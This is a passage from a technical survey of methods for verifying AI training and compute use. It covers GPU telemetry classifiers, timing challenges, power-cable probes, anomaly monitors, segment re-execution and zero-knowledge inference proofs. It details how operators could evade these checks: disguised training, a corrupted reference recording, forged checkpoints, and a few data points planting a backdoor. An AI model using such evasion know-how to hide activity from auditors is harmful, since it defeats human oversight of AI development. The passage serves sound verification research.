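Rahman and Tajdari treat the white-box round as a "disaster scenario for governance". They compare it to a developer who infiltrates the regulator, steals the classifier and designs a workload to defeat it. For a domestic regulator that keeps its classifier secret, this is a reasonable description. (Rahman and Tajdari released their own classifier so that other researchers could try to defeat it.)

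A state that accepts monitoring by a rival will want to examine the detector first, to make sure that it doesn't extract secrets and that the rival can't rig it to produce false accusations. The detector therefore has to be open to both states. The flexHEG device would be open source for the same reason. With an open detector, white-box attacks become the normal case, because an attacker doesn't have to steal anything to learn how it works.

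This objection seems right for treaties, so the relevant detection rate for an unseen disguise is 43 to 87 per cent rather than 95.2. Even that range comes from a classifier trained on other white-box disguises. The classifier that the attackers had studied had detection rates from 6 to 100 per cent, depending on the disguise.

Openness would also slow the auditor down. In the experiment, the auditor retrained its model immediately after each round. Under a treaty, both states would presumably have to approve each new version, and the operator would also receive a copy.

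Even if the method is public, the auditor could keep its random measurement schedule secret. That would help against a disguise that depends on the timing of the measurements, but it would do little against one that changes how the training looks throughout. Rahman and Tajdari call for more white-box rounds because they don't yet know whether the classifier would keep improving or whether a well-informed operator could always evade it.

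### Eight GPUs at most

The experiments used at most eight GPUs, all in a single server. Training on several GPUs was easier to detect than training on one. The classifier caught 99.6 to 100 per cent of the multi-GPU disguises it had not seen before, which Rahman and Tajdari attribute to the regular traffic between GPUs that train together.

They expect training across many servers to be just as distinctive, since it also needs a lot of communication. That is a reasonable guess, but the links between servers differ from those between GPUs inside a server, and the disguises might differ too. The tests were also much smaller than the example run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes about 69 million GPU-hours. The whole data set covers 117 GPU-hours, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters.

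The disguises were also fairly simple to program. Rahman and Tajdari wrote them in PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks, and didn't try rewriting the low-level programs that run on the GPU. A large AI company or a state could afford engineers to do that. The tests covered only NVIDIA chips, so an auditor would need new experiments for Google's or Huawei's.

### Timing a task instead of trusting the readings

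Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, try to do without trusted readings altogether. In their hardest case, the operator may have altered both the server and the GPU's firmware. The auditor therefore ignores the GPU's sensors, sends it a task, checks the answer, and times how long it took. They propose four tasks:

- **A hash puzzle.** The GPU searches by trial and error for an input whose hash falls below a target. The hash function needs a lot of memory, which makes it slow on most other hardware.
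- **A matrix puzzle.** The GPU multiplies large matrices until a hash of the result falls below a target. This occupies its tensor cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic in AI. The auditor can check a product with much less work than it took to compute.
- **A delay task.** The GPU squares a number again and again. Each step needs the previous result, so extra processors can't finish the chain sooner.
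- **A memory test.** The GPU stores a large block of random data. At unpredictable moments, the auditor sends a nonce, and the GPU must combine it with the stored data and return a hash.

The memory test gave the clearest result. Monfared and colleagues stored a 60-gigabyte block on an H100. Moving the block to the server's ordinary memory delayed the answers by more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to notice. Keeping the block on an 80-gigabyte H100 leaves only about 20 gigabytes for other work. When the researchers ran a 72-billion-parameter model on the same GPU, part of the block no longer fitted, and the answers slowed.

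The two puzzles need more statistics, because a GPU can find a solution early or late by luck. If it makes R attempts per second and each succeeds with probability p, it solves λ = Rp puzzles per second on average. The auditor adds up the times for n puzzles to get a total S, and accepts the GPU if

S ≤ χ²(2n, 1−α) ÷ (2λ_min) + n·t₀

Here λ_min is the slowest acceptable rate, t₀ allows for network delay, α is the chance of wrongly rejecting a GPU that just meets the requirement, and χ²(2n, 1−α) is a value from the standard chi-squared table.

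With 20 puzzles and α at 5 per cent, the limit is about 1.4 times the expected total, ignoring network delay. A GPU working at only 70 per cent of the required rate would still pass about half the time. With 200 puzzles, it would pass less than once in 1,000 attempts. Using 200 puzzles therefore makes the test much more reliable, but also ten times as long.

Monfared and colleagues found that the puzzles and the delay task slowed down when a language model ran on the same GPU, generally more so for larger models. All of those models were doing inference, so a slow answer indicates that the GPU is busy but not whether it is training. The method seems most useful for GPUs that the operator has declared idle, because an auditor accounting for a cluster's GPU-hours has to check idle time too.

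The operator could also cheat by passing the task to an identical GPU elsewhere. The researchers describe a fingerprint based on small rounding differences in arithmetic, but it identifies only the model of GPU, not the individual chip. An auditor could challenge all the declared GPUs at once, so that the operator would need a spare for each busy one. The paper gives no false-positive or false-negative rates and leaves the exact pass marks for future work.

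In ten-minute trials, the puzzles and the delay task ran continuously, used more power and noticeably slowed the language model. The memory test ran at random intervals of up to two minutes and had almost no effect on speed or power. But it reserves most of the GPU's memory, so an operator who needs that memory for a large model couldn't run the test while serving customers.

### The cost of more detailed readings

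Auditors could also ask for much more detail than nine readings a second. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the GPU's performance counters, which record how much arithmetic and memory traffic each small program on the chip produces. It reads the counters with Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA tool that programmers normally use to diagnose slow code.

The project's code page, sept-usc's *Wave*, describes tests of whether a model is at least as large, or at most as large, as claimed. A customer could use the first test to check that a cloud company is running the large model they paid for, and an auditor could use the second to check a limit on model size. The tests concern inference, so their accuracy can't be compared directly with the 98.2 per cent for detecting training.

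NVML readings have no measurable effect on a job, but according to Rahman and Tajdari, Wave's profiling adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to its running time. A job that normally takes an hour would take 13 to 54 hours.

No operator would accept that slowdown for a whole training run, but an auditor could profile small samples. Profiling 0.1 per cent of the work would add between 1.2 and 5.3 per cent to the total computing time. Petrie and Aarne guessed that developers would tolerate about 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation, so this might be barely acceptable. The auditor would have to choose the samples at random and without warning.

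Profiling also conflicts with attestation on current chips, because NVIDIA's confidential mode turns off the performance counters. An auditor who wants to read them would need the sampled job to run without that mode.

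## Laboratory tests with current probes owned by the auditor

An auditor who doubts a GPU's own readings can clamp a current sensor around its power cable. The current depends on what the chip is doing, and the operator's software cannot change what the sensor records. An operator could still disguise a job, but only by changing how it runs, which usually takes extra computing time.

### A coil around the power cable

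Two studies from late 2026 used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop of wound wire that closes around a cable without cutting it. When the current in the cable changes, so does its magnetic field, which induces a voltage in the coil:

v = M × di/dt

Here i is the current, t is time and M is a constant that depends on the coil's shape. Electronics attached to the coil add up the voltage over time to recover the current. A steady current induces no voltage, so the probe measures fluctuations in the current but not its constant part. An auditor needs a different meter to measure total energy.

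Training produces a recognisable pattern in these fluctuations. The forward and backward passes keep the GPU's arithmetic units busy, but the optimizer update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the arithmetic units wait and the current dips. Inference has no optimizer update. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this dip distinguishes training more clearly than anything else in the signal.

### Recognising training from examples

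In their September 2026 study, Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work on one NVIDIA H200, sampling the current about ten million times a second. They recorded 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, during inference and three kinds of training. They also recorded 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU.

They summarised each recording in 30 numbers, mostly describing how strong the fluctuations were at different frequencies. A two-stage random forest, like the one Rahman and Tajdari used for telemetry, classified 97 per cent of recordings correctly when tested on language models that weren't in its training data. Labelling every recording as training would have been right 55 per cent of the time.

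Accuracy was still about 95 per cent when only one in every 256 samples was used. In a large installation with 10,000 probes, at two bytes per sample, this would cut the data produced from nearly 200 gigabytes a second to less than one.

The inference recordings covered only prompt processing, in which a model reads a whole text at once. They didn't include generating answers token by token, which is much of what a chatbot's GPUs do. The 97 per cent accuracy therefore may not hold in a data hall that serves customers.

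Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. The ranges below are 95 per cent intervals across the 17 models.

| Class of disguise | Detection by a classifier trained on ordinary work | Detection after adding examples of the other three disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging the training step | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing training down | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
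| Mixing LoRA training with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The LoRA disguise, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

LoRA was also the hardest case for the telemetry classifier. Because it updates so few weights, the dip is short and barely affects numbers that describe the whole five seconds. The added rule looks for the dip itself:

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median)

Both quantities measure the strength of the fluctuations. Steady work gives a depth near 0, while the disguised LoRA recordings typically reached 0.68. If the depth exceeds a threshold and the fluctuations during the dip are mostly slow, the rule changes the label from inference to training. The second condition distinguishes an update from a pause in the GPU's work.

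Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold so that the rule caused no extra false alarms on the ordinary recordings they used for calibration, but it did cause some on recordings they had held out. They also designed the rule for this particular disguise, so the 98 per cent doesn't show how well it would work against a new one.

The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent on the four models for which the study lists the slowdown. This partly answers a question that Rahman and Tajdari left open. The three disguises that still trained all of a model's weights reduced speed by 28 to 56 per cent. If the same reductions held for a large cluster, the 145-day run on 20,000 GPUs from the earlier example would take about 200 to 330 days.

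### Recognising departures from permitted work

A classifier of this kind depends on the auditor's examples of cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an alternative that doesn't need such examples. Inspectors get temporary access to the operator's code, record the signals of permitted work, and later flag any signals that differ from those recordings.

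In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Tom Kimpson of the University of Melbourne tested this idea on 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. Kimpson fitted an isolation forest only to the declared workloads, which were generating tokens, processing prompts and standing idle. This method repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high score to any five-second window that a few splits can separate from the rest. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that only 5 per cent of windows exceeded in a separate set of declared recordings.

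The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of training windows, including those in which training was disguised in one of five ways. Some disguises changed the timing or power of training, and others shared the GPU between training and inference.

Kimpson also ran the model as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when the model flagged three of five successive windows. The test day contained 188 usable episodes of training hidden among declared inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

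However, the margin was thin. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The hidden run that most resembled declared work had a lowest score of 0.658, against a threshold of 0.629. Kimpson didn't tune the disguises against the detector or include the LoRA disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp had the most trouble with. An operator who tuned a disguise or used the LoRA one might get below the threshold.

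### When the reference recording is wrong

The reference recording consists of the examples that the model learns from and the recordings that set the threshold. If a permitted job is missing from both, the monitor flags it as foreign whenever it runs. When Kimpson left out idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the GPU's idle time. Such a monitor is useless, but the auditor can see the problem and record the missing job.

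A corrupted recording is more dangerous because the monitor raises fewer alarms. Suppose the operator secretly trains a model while the auditor is recording. If that training gets into the examples the monitor learns from, the monitor learns to treat it as permitted. If it gets into the recordings that set the threshold, its high scores push the threshold up. Kimpson added 18 windows of training (90 seconds) to the 340 windows (about 28 minutes) that set the threshold. The monitor then missed every window of the disguised run that most resembled declared work. It also flagged permitted work less often than before, so the auditor would have had no reason to suspect the recording.

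An honest mistake can have the same effect. In another test, Kimpson left idle time and prompt processing out of the examples but included idle time when setting the threshold. The model classed idle time as unusual, which raised the threshold. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.

An auditor can check for this by running known training and seeing whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of the undisguised training, while the one that missed the 188 episodes flagged only 0.17 per cent. But the test training has to resemble what an operator might hide. After Kimpson added the 90 seconds of training, the monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of undisguised training, so it would have passed a check that used only undisguised training.

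The auditor therefore has to witness the recording and know which code is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could live on site for a time, with limited contact with home. The operator could also run the model on harmless data, since questions about sports and about cybersecurity should produce similar signals.

An auditor may need more than one visit to collect reference measurements. In a small check, Kimpson used references of about four minutes, each from a single run. On average, they flagged 29 per cent of token generation from other days, compared with 11 per cent of the rest of the same run.

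### Comparing the two designs

| | Learning examples of cheating | Learning only permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor needs | Examples of training, disguises and other work | Witnessed recordings of every declared workload |
| Where the recordings come from | Usually the auditor's own GPUs | The operator's GPUs |
| What an alarm means | The GPU appears to be training | The work doesn't resemble the declaration |
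| Main weakness | New disguises and unfamiliar permitted work | A faulty reference and undeclared but harmless work |

The two designs performed almost equally well on the same GPU. Kimpson trained a classifier on examples of training and disguises, and tested it on each class of disguise after leaving that class out of the examples. The classifier detected every window in four of the five classes, and 76 per cent of windows in the weakest run of the fifth.

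The classifiers did worse when they were trained on data from another source. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's two classifiers from their published data and applied them to the new recordings. The version trained on disguises flagged every window of declared prompt processing as training. The version trained without disguises flagged only 2.4 per cent of those windows, but completely missed one of the runs that shared the GPU with inference. Differences in equipment may explain part of this, and the rebuilt classifier was less accurate on the original data than the published one. Even so, an auditor could not have known in advance which of the two would fail, or how.

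A monitor that learns only permitted work suits a data hall that runs a few models for months, but it would be a poor choice for a university cluster where researchers bring new programs every day. When Kimpson's GPU ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor's alarm was on 99.8 per cent of the time, while the classifier raised no alarms.

A detector that learns only what permitted work looks like has an advantage against a capable state, because hidden training must resemble a particular declared job rather than just look unlike training. Baker and colleagues suggest that an operator might compress a declared job into fewer GPU-hours while keeping its physical pattern, which would leave GPU time to spare.

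### Alarms among 10,000 GPUs

One alarm in 8.8 hours is manageable for a single GPU. If the same rate applied to 10,000, the auditor would receive

10,000 × 24 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 27,000

alarms a day. That figure mainly describes idle GPUs, because 8.35 of the 8.8 hours were idle time and the alarm occurred then. The monitor raised no alarms during declared inference, but Kimpson tested it on less than half an hour of that. With so little data, the true rate could be as high as 6.3 alarms an hour, or 1.5 million a day across the hall.

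More testing could settle this fairly easily. To be 95 per cent confident that the hall would produce fewer than 100 false alarms a day, an auditor would need about 7,200 GPU-hours of permitted work without an alarm. A hundred GPUs with probes could run for that many hours in three days.

The auditor could also look for GPUs that are in alarm at the same time. False alarms on idle GPUs were brief and took up at most about 0.1 per cent of the time, so around ten of the 10,000 GPUs would be in alarm at any moment. If false alarms on different GPUs are unrelated, the 790 or so GPUs needed for a run of 10^25 FLOP in a year should stand out. But a software update could set off thousands of alarms at once, and neither study tested more than one GPU at a time.

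An alarm should lead to questions before any accusation. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but may have an innocent explanation. The monitor flagged a training program that discarded every weight update, so an alarm doesn't show that a model changed.

When evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more closely. If that doesn't settle the matter, more people may need to see the operator's code. In an extreme case, the auditor could demand that some or all of the clusters shut down during the investigation.

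With thousands of alarms a day, requests for clarification would have to be automatic. The operator's system could send the job record for the time of each alarm, and the auditor could rerun a random sample of those jobs. Inspectors would then have time to investigate alarms that persist or affect many GPUs at once.

### How much hidden work a power meter allows

Identifying the type of work is easier than measuring how much of it ran. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, assume a perfect meter outside the operator's control and ask how much undeclared work it could miss. Their answer depends on the energy that each operation uses:

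C_hidden ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × C_declared + ΔE₀] ÷ r_hidden

C is a number of operations. r_low and r_high are the least and most energy a declared operation could plausibly use, and r_hidden is the least a hidden operation could use. ΔE₀ is the uncertainty about energy used for anything other than computation.

The energy an operation uses depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage. An operator can run the declared work with less energy than the auditor assumes and use the difference for other work.

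The researchers made their measurements on NVIDIA's A100, an older data-centre GPU. When declared work used about 22 per cent of the GPU's capacity, the formula allowed hidden work equal to 72 per cent of capacity. In a test, they hid work equal to 41 per cent of capacity. The hidden work used 8-bit integers, which they consider unsuitable for training a leading model from scratch.

In the worst case, the limit on hidden work was 116 per cent of capacity. It can exceed 100 per cent because capacity is counted in the slower 16-bit format. The limit fell to 66 per cent if the hidden work also had to use that format.

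It fell to 5.9 per cent under much stronger conditions. The auditor would have to rerun the declared work, know the chip's clock speed, and assume that hidden work used at least as much energy as the language-model computations in the study. No deployable method can observe the clock speed from outside. A power meter is therefore most useful alongside re-execution and can't replace it.

### From one card to a data centre

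Both current-probe studies used a single H200 plug-in card, and Kimpson's language model had only 168 million parameters. Tests on other GPUs and much larger models are still needed.

The card draws power through a cable that the probe's coil can fit around. In many large training servers, the GPUs are modules mounted directly on a board and have no such cable. According to Baker and colleagues, precise measurements may require adding a part between each of thousands of chips and its power supply.

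Auditors could fit probes to a sample of GPUs. If 790 of 10,000 GPUs took part in a hidden run, 56 randomly placed probes would have a 99 per cent chance of covering at least one of them. But the operator could see the probes and run the job on other GPUs. To prevent this, auditors would have to move the probes without warning, or fit identical cases to every GPU and keep secret which ones contained a working probe.

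The probes also need protection. Kimpson assumes that the operator can't touch them. An operator with access might move a coil to a cable that supplies a GPU doing permitted work. Baker and colleagues recommend tamper-evident enclosures, cameras, and searches for hidden power cables. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the regulator would probably need to monitor the site continuously.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, expect that realistic agreements will rarely allow a probe on every GPU, so they propose metering the power supply to a rack or a whole building. During a large training run, thousands of GPUs alternate about once a second between computing together and exchanging gradients, which uses less power. The researchers' method follows this rhythm even when it drifts.

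In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter needed to take only two readings a second. The most effective disguise made the rhythm irregular and hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but the method still detected 87 per cent of runs disguised this way within a day. In a small training experiment, this disguise required 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result.

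These figures are encouraging, but the power data came from a mathematical model, not a real data centre. Some permitted jobs have a similar rhythm. Batteries between the GPUs and the meter could also smooth out the rhythm, and an operator might legitimately install them to protect the electricity grid. The auditor would then need a meter between the batteries and the GPUs.

### What the readings could reveal

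A signal detailed enough to expose training may also expose secrets. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) identified a model's family with over 89 per cent accuracy from just seven readings a second of a GPU's power and temperature. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extracted model parameters from electromagnetic emissions measured close to the chip, and still detected some leakage a metre away.

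Stealing a complete model this way looks much harder. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) concludes that nobody has yet shown how to recover all of a model's exact weights from power readings under realistic conditions. In the paper's simulations with realistic noise, recovering even the first layer of a fairly small image-recognition network required more than ten million recordings. An approximate copy needs far fewer recordings than an exact one, but it was also infeasible at realistic noise levels. For now, a probe seems more likely to reveal a model's design than its weights, though a company or government may want to keep the design secret too.

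The operator could reduce the risk by keeping the raw recordings on site. Baker and colleagues propose simple, open-source devices that both sides can inspect, with strict limits on what they transmit. Inspectors could read the logs under the operator's supervision, as they do at nuclear facilities. A probe might then send out only its alarms, and the auditor would ask for the underlying recording only when an alarm needed investigating.

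## Computational evidence: attested jobs, re-execution and cryptographic proofs

A power sensor can suggest that a GPU is training, but it can't identify the model, the data or the training program. To check those, an auditor needs evidence about the computation itself. The operator can provide it by running the job inside attested software that signs the result, letting the auditor repeat part of the job, or supplying a cryptographic proof that the result is correct.

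### A safety test that signs its own result

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype of an attested job that tests a finished model. The developer wants to keep the model's weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret, because a developer who knew them could train the model to pass. Neither has to show its files to the other:

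1. A TEE starts from a published software image, creates a new encryption key, and signs a report that ties the key to the image.
2. The developer and the auditor check the report. The developer then uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test program and questions.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area that keeps code supplied by either party from interfering with the rest of the system.
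4. The TEE signs a statement and publishes it in a public log. The signature binds together the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, the measurements of the software image, and the result.

A user can later talk to the model inside another TEE, which stops if the model's hash differs from the one in the log.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the CPUs of Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, which is 2.2 times the $2.61 for the same number of CPU cores without the enclave and about 48 times the $0.12 for a GPU. (The paper gives the GPU comparison as 21.7 times, but that figure matches the cost ratio for the CPUs without the enclave.) Most of the extra cost over the GPU comes from using CPUs, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with confidential computing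 to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference.

Compression lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test from 58.9 to 51.4 per cent, and the tested model was no longer exactly the one the developer had made. To link the two, the design adds another attested job, in which a TEE compresses the full model and signs a statement containing the hashes of both versions. Training could be attested in the same way, with a signature that links the starting weights, the data and the program to the final weights. But a large training run uses thousands of GPUs, far more than any current product protects as one unit.

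The signature is also only as reliable as the TEE, since an operator with a stolen signing key could attach any test score to any model. In the prototype, Amazon, not the developer, holds the hardware, which makes such an attack harder but requires everyone to trust Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on TEEs from several vendors, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. But this weakens secrecy, since a break in any of those TEEs could expose the model and the questions.

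### Repeating segments of a training run

Re-execution needs less trust in the operator's hardware. The auditor reruns parts of a training transcript, like the one in Shavit's protocol, on a machine that both sides trust. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking the training runs behind scientific papers, sets out the procedure in detail:

1. The trainer divides the run into segments with a fixed number of steps. For each segment, it saves the weights at the start and end, the optimizer's internal state, the state of any random changes to the data, and a list of the batches used.
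2. The trainer hashes these files into a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers two hashes below it, up to a single root hash that covers everything. It publishes the root.
3. A random number that nobody could have known before publication, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, selects the segments to check.
4. The checker confirms that the files for those segments belong to the published root, loads the starting weights, repeats the steps, and compares the result with the recorded end.

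The Merkle tree lets the trainer reveal one file without revealing the rest. With 10,000 files, showing that a file belongs to the tree takes only 14 additional hashes. Publishing the tree's root before the selection prevents the trainer from computing only the selected segments honestly.

The segments also have to join up. *OVIG* (2026), another design for replaying training, splits a run of N steps into ⌈N/s⌉ segments of up to s steps, and the recorded end of each segment is also the start of the next. This prevents a trainer from assembling a transcript from honest pieces of unrelated runs.

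The formula for sampling chips applies to segments too. If 1 per cent of the segments are false, 300 random checks find at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. This holds for a run of any length, but longer segments take more computation to check. If the run of 10^26 FLOP has 10,000 segments, repeating 300 of them takes about 2.1 million GPU-hours, or 87 days on 1,000 GPUs. With 100,000 segments it takes about nine days, but the operator has to store ten times as many copies of the weights. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, each copy takes about 810 gigabytes, so 100,000 copies take 81 petabytes. *SciCheck* saves space by drawing the sample at regular intervals during training, after which the trainer deletes everything that wasn't selected.

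*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that partial re-execution can verify practically every property of a run, including the model's design, settings and data. This is true of the segments the auditor repeats, but a single false segment can hide a great deal. Suppose the operator secretly trains a model on forbidden data, then writes a transcript in which one segment jumps from the honestly trained weights to the secret ones. If the other 9,999 segments are genuine, 300 random checks have only a 3 per cent chance of finding the false one.

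The auditor can improve the odds of catching a false segment by measuring how far the weights moved in every segment and rerunning the segments with the largest moves. Measuring the moves takes much less computation than rerunning every segment. A careful operator would spread the jump in the weights over many segments so that each move looks normal, but this creates more false segments and makes random checks more likely to find one.

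### Early methods and how they failed

Replaying saved checkpoints goes back to proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. Other researchers soon forged proofs that passed its checks, and Shavit had this failure in mind when he left open how to check a transcript securely.

The weakness was that the checker has to accept an end point that is only close to the recorded one, because two GPUs can give slightly different results for the same training step. A forger who has only the final weights can invent a series of checkpoints that lead to them in small changes, then adjust the data until re-running each segment ends close enough to the next checkpoint. If this takes less computing than real training, a transcript that passes the check doesn't show that the training took place.

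Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a different kind of test in 2023, based on memorisation. A language model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. An auditor can test each saved checkpoint on some of the declared data and see whether it predicts the most recent batches better than the rest. This makes it harder to fake checkpoints or misreport the order of training.

The test is much weaker at detecting undeclared additions to the training data. Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that a model can show the expected pattern of memorisation for all the declared data and still have trained on other data. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) add in *OPEN-1B* that a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. Random replay can also miss these points, because they may affect only one or two segments.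 Such a small addition hardly matters for a rule on total compute, but it could be the most important thing to find if a rule bans certain data or a government is worried about sabotage.

### Why two GPUs give different answers

An auditor could shrink the tolerance to zero if every machine gave exactly the same result. The main obstacle is rounding. A computer stores a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the answer. With three significant digits,

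(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101.

A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and different chips combine them in different orders, which can slightly change the results. These differences are tiny at first but can grow during training because each step builds on the last.

Most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode that gives the same result each time on the same machine, but an auditor with different hardware can still get a different result. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the trainer record how it rounded certain numbers so that the auditor could round them the same way. *Hawkeye* (2026) criticises an approach of this kind because the rounding records take up a lot of storage.

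*Verde* (2025) describes a software library called RepOps that fixes the order of the operations on every machine. Donaghy and colleagues, from the company Gensyn, then used RepOps to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. They had to remove several other differences between chips:

- Some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round after each operation. RepOps forces all of them to round twice.
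- Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, so RepOps makes NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary CPUs do the same.
- Each type of chip generates different random numbers from the same seed. RepOps computes each random number from the seed and its position in the sequence, which gives the same value everywhere.
- The order of the training data usually depends on how many GPUs share the work. The OPEN-1B data form one fixed sequence, whatever the size of the cluster.

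Anyone can now repeat a step of this run on a single NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or a CPU, and compare the result bit for bit. Nobody could repeat the whole run on one such machine, so Donaghy and colleagues ask many volunteers to check different steps.

This could be useful to rival states, because each could repeat the calculation on chips it trusts. But OPEN-1B publishes its data, its code and a copy of the weights every 100 steps. A company that keeps its model secret would need the trusted cluster instead. The largest runs also use about a million times as much compute as a state could quickly repeat on a few chips of its own.

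*Hawkeye* leaves the GPU's programs unchanged and imitates the GPU on a CPU. It reproduced NVIDIA's matrix multiplications exactly in every test, with matrices of up to 4,096 by 4,096. The checker only needs to know which type of GPU did the original work, which an attestation report contains. Because a full training step also includes other operations, and a CPU is far too slow to repeat long segments, the method seems best suited to spot checks of individual multiplications.

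Even with perfect reproducibility, occasional chip errors can still cause mismatches. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite rates of one undetected error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At those rates, the 69 million GPU-hours of the example run would contain between about 700 and 7,000 errors. If each one changed the recorded weights, between 20 and 150 of the 300 repeated segments would fail to match, even though the operator was honest. An operator could also disguise deliberate changes as hardware errors, and the paper lists telling the two apart as an open problem. Until somebody solves it, auditors who demand an exact match will accuse honest operators, but tolerating a few errors could let some deliberate changes pass.

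### Checking the run while it happens

Liu and Sharma's system, Training Witnesses, is designed to store fewer copies of the weights by making a short fingerprint of them at every update. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower random matrix and hashes the result. It also hashes the data and the optimizer's state, then adds the fingerprint and these hashes to a signed chain in which each record depends on the previous one. The system immediately repeats randomly chosen updates to check that the declared training program leads from one fingerprint to the next.

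The random table makes it difficult to cheat with small changes. Liu and Sharma prove that a change to the weights can escape the fingerprint only if it alters many of them, and the random repeats detect such changes more easily. In a run with 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent. An auditor can later check that a particular text was in the training data or, if the operator discloses the data and the model, that it was absent.

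However, the fast version depends on a small program that runs on the operator's own machine and signs the chain. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume that the trainer can't copy it, change it or imitate its signatures. That may be good enough for its intended use, a public ranking of research models. But an operator facing a treaty would have months to reverse-engineer the program and could then sign a false record. A version for treaty audits would have to run the program in a TEE or replace it with a cryptographic proof. Liu and Sharma's formal security argument relies on secure attestation of this kind, for example through a proof system, but the fast version omits it to save time.

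### FlashProve: a proof for every reply

A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator convince the auditor of a statement without revealing the secrets behind it. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the secret weights. It then runs the calculation and builds a proof from the intermediate results. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment, which takes much less work than repeating the calculation. Nobody has to trust a chip maker, a TEE or a shared cluster.

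The drawback has always been the computing time needed to construct the proof. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, an early system needed about an hour to prove one inference by a model with 81 million parameters, and a later one took just under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion.

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that handles a model with 400 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for users to check that a reply came from the model they asked for, and not from a cheaper one or from an attacker. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main measurements for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick:

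| | Measured result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Speed of proving on one H100 | About 110 tokens per second |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check a proof on a CPU | 17 to 21 seconds |

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for the same model, Maverick, took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve averages 1,000 tokens every nine seconds. Part of the gain comes from Maverick being a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, so FlashProve has to prove the work of about 17 billion parameters instead of 400 billion. Razzaq (2026) notes in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that FlashProve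 is limited to 1,024 tokens per request, much less than a long conversation or document.

The team wrote FlashProve's main security guarantees in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. One of FlashProve's two verifiers is also written in Lean, and the Lean proofs establish that it accepts only statements the security theorem covers. The program that constructs the cryptographic proofs has no such guarantee, but an auditor has less reason to worry about it because a mistake there shouldn't make the verifier accept a false claim. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the code that runs all agree, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

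Proving a reply takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as generating it, so no company would prove every reply, but it could prove a random sample. Proving one request in a thousand would add 7 to 9 per cent to the GPU time. This works only if the auditor can draw the sample from a complete request log that the operator cannot edit.

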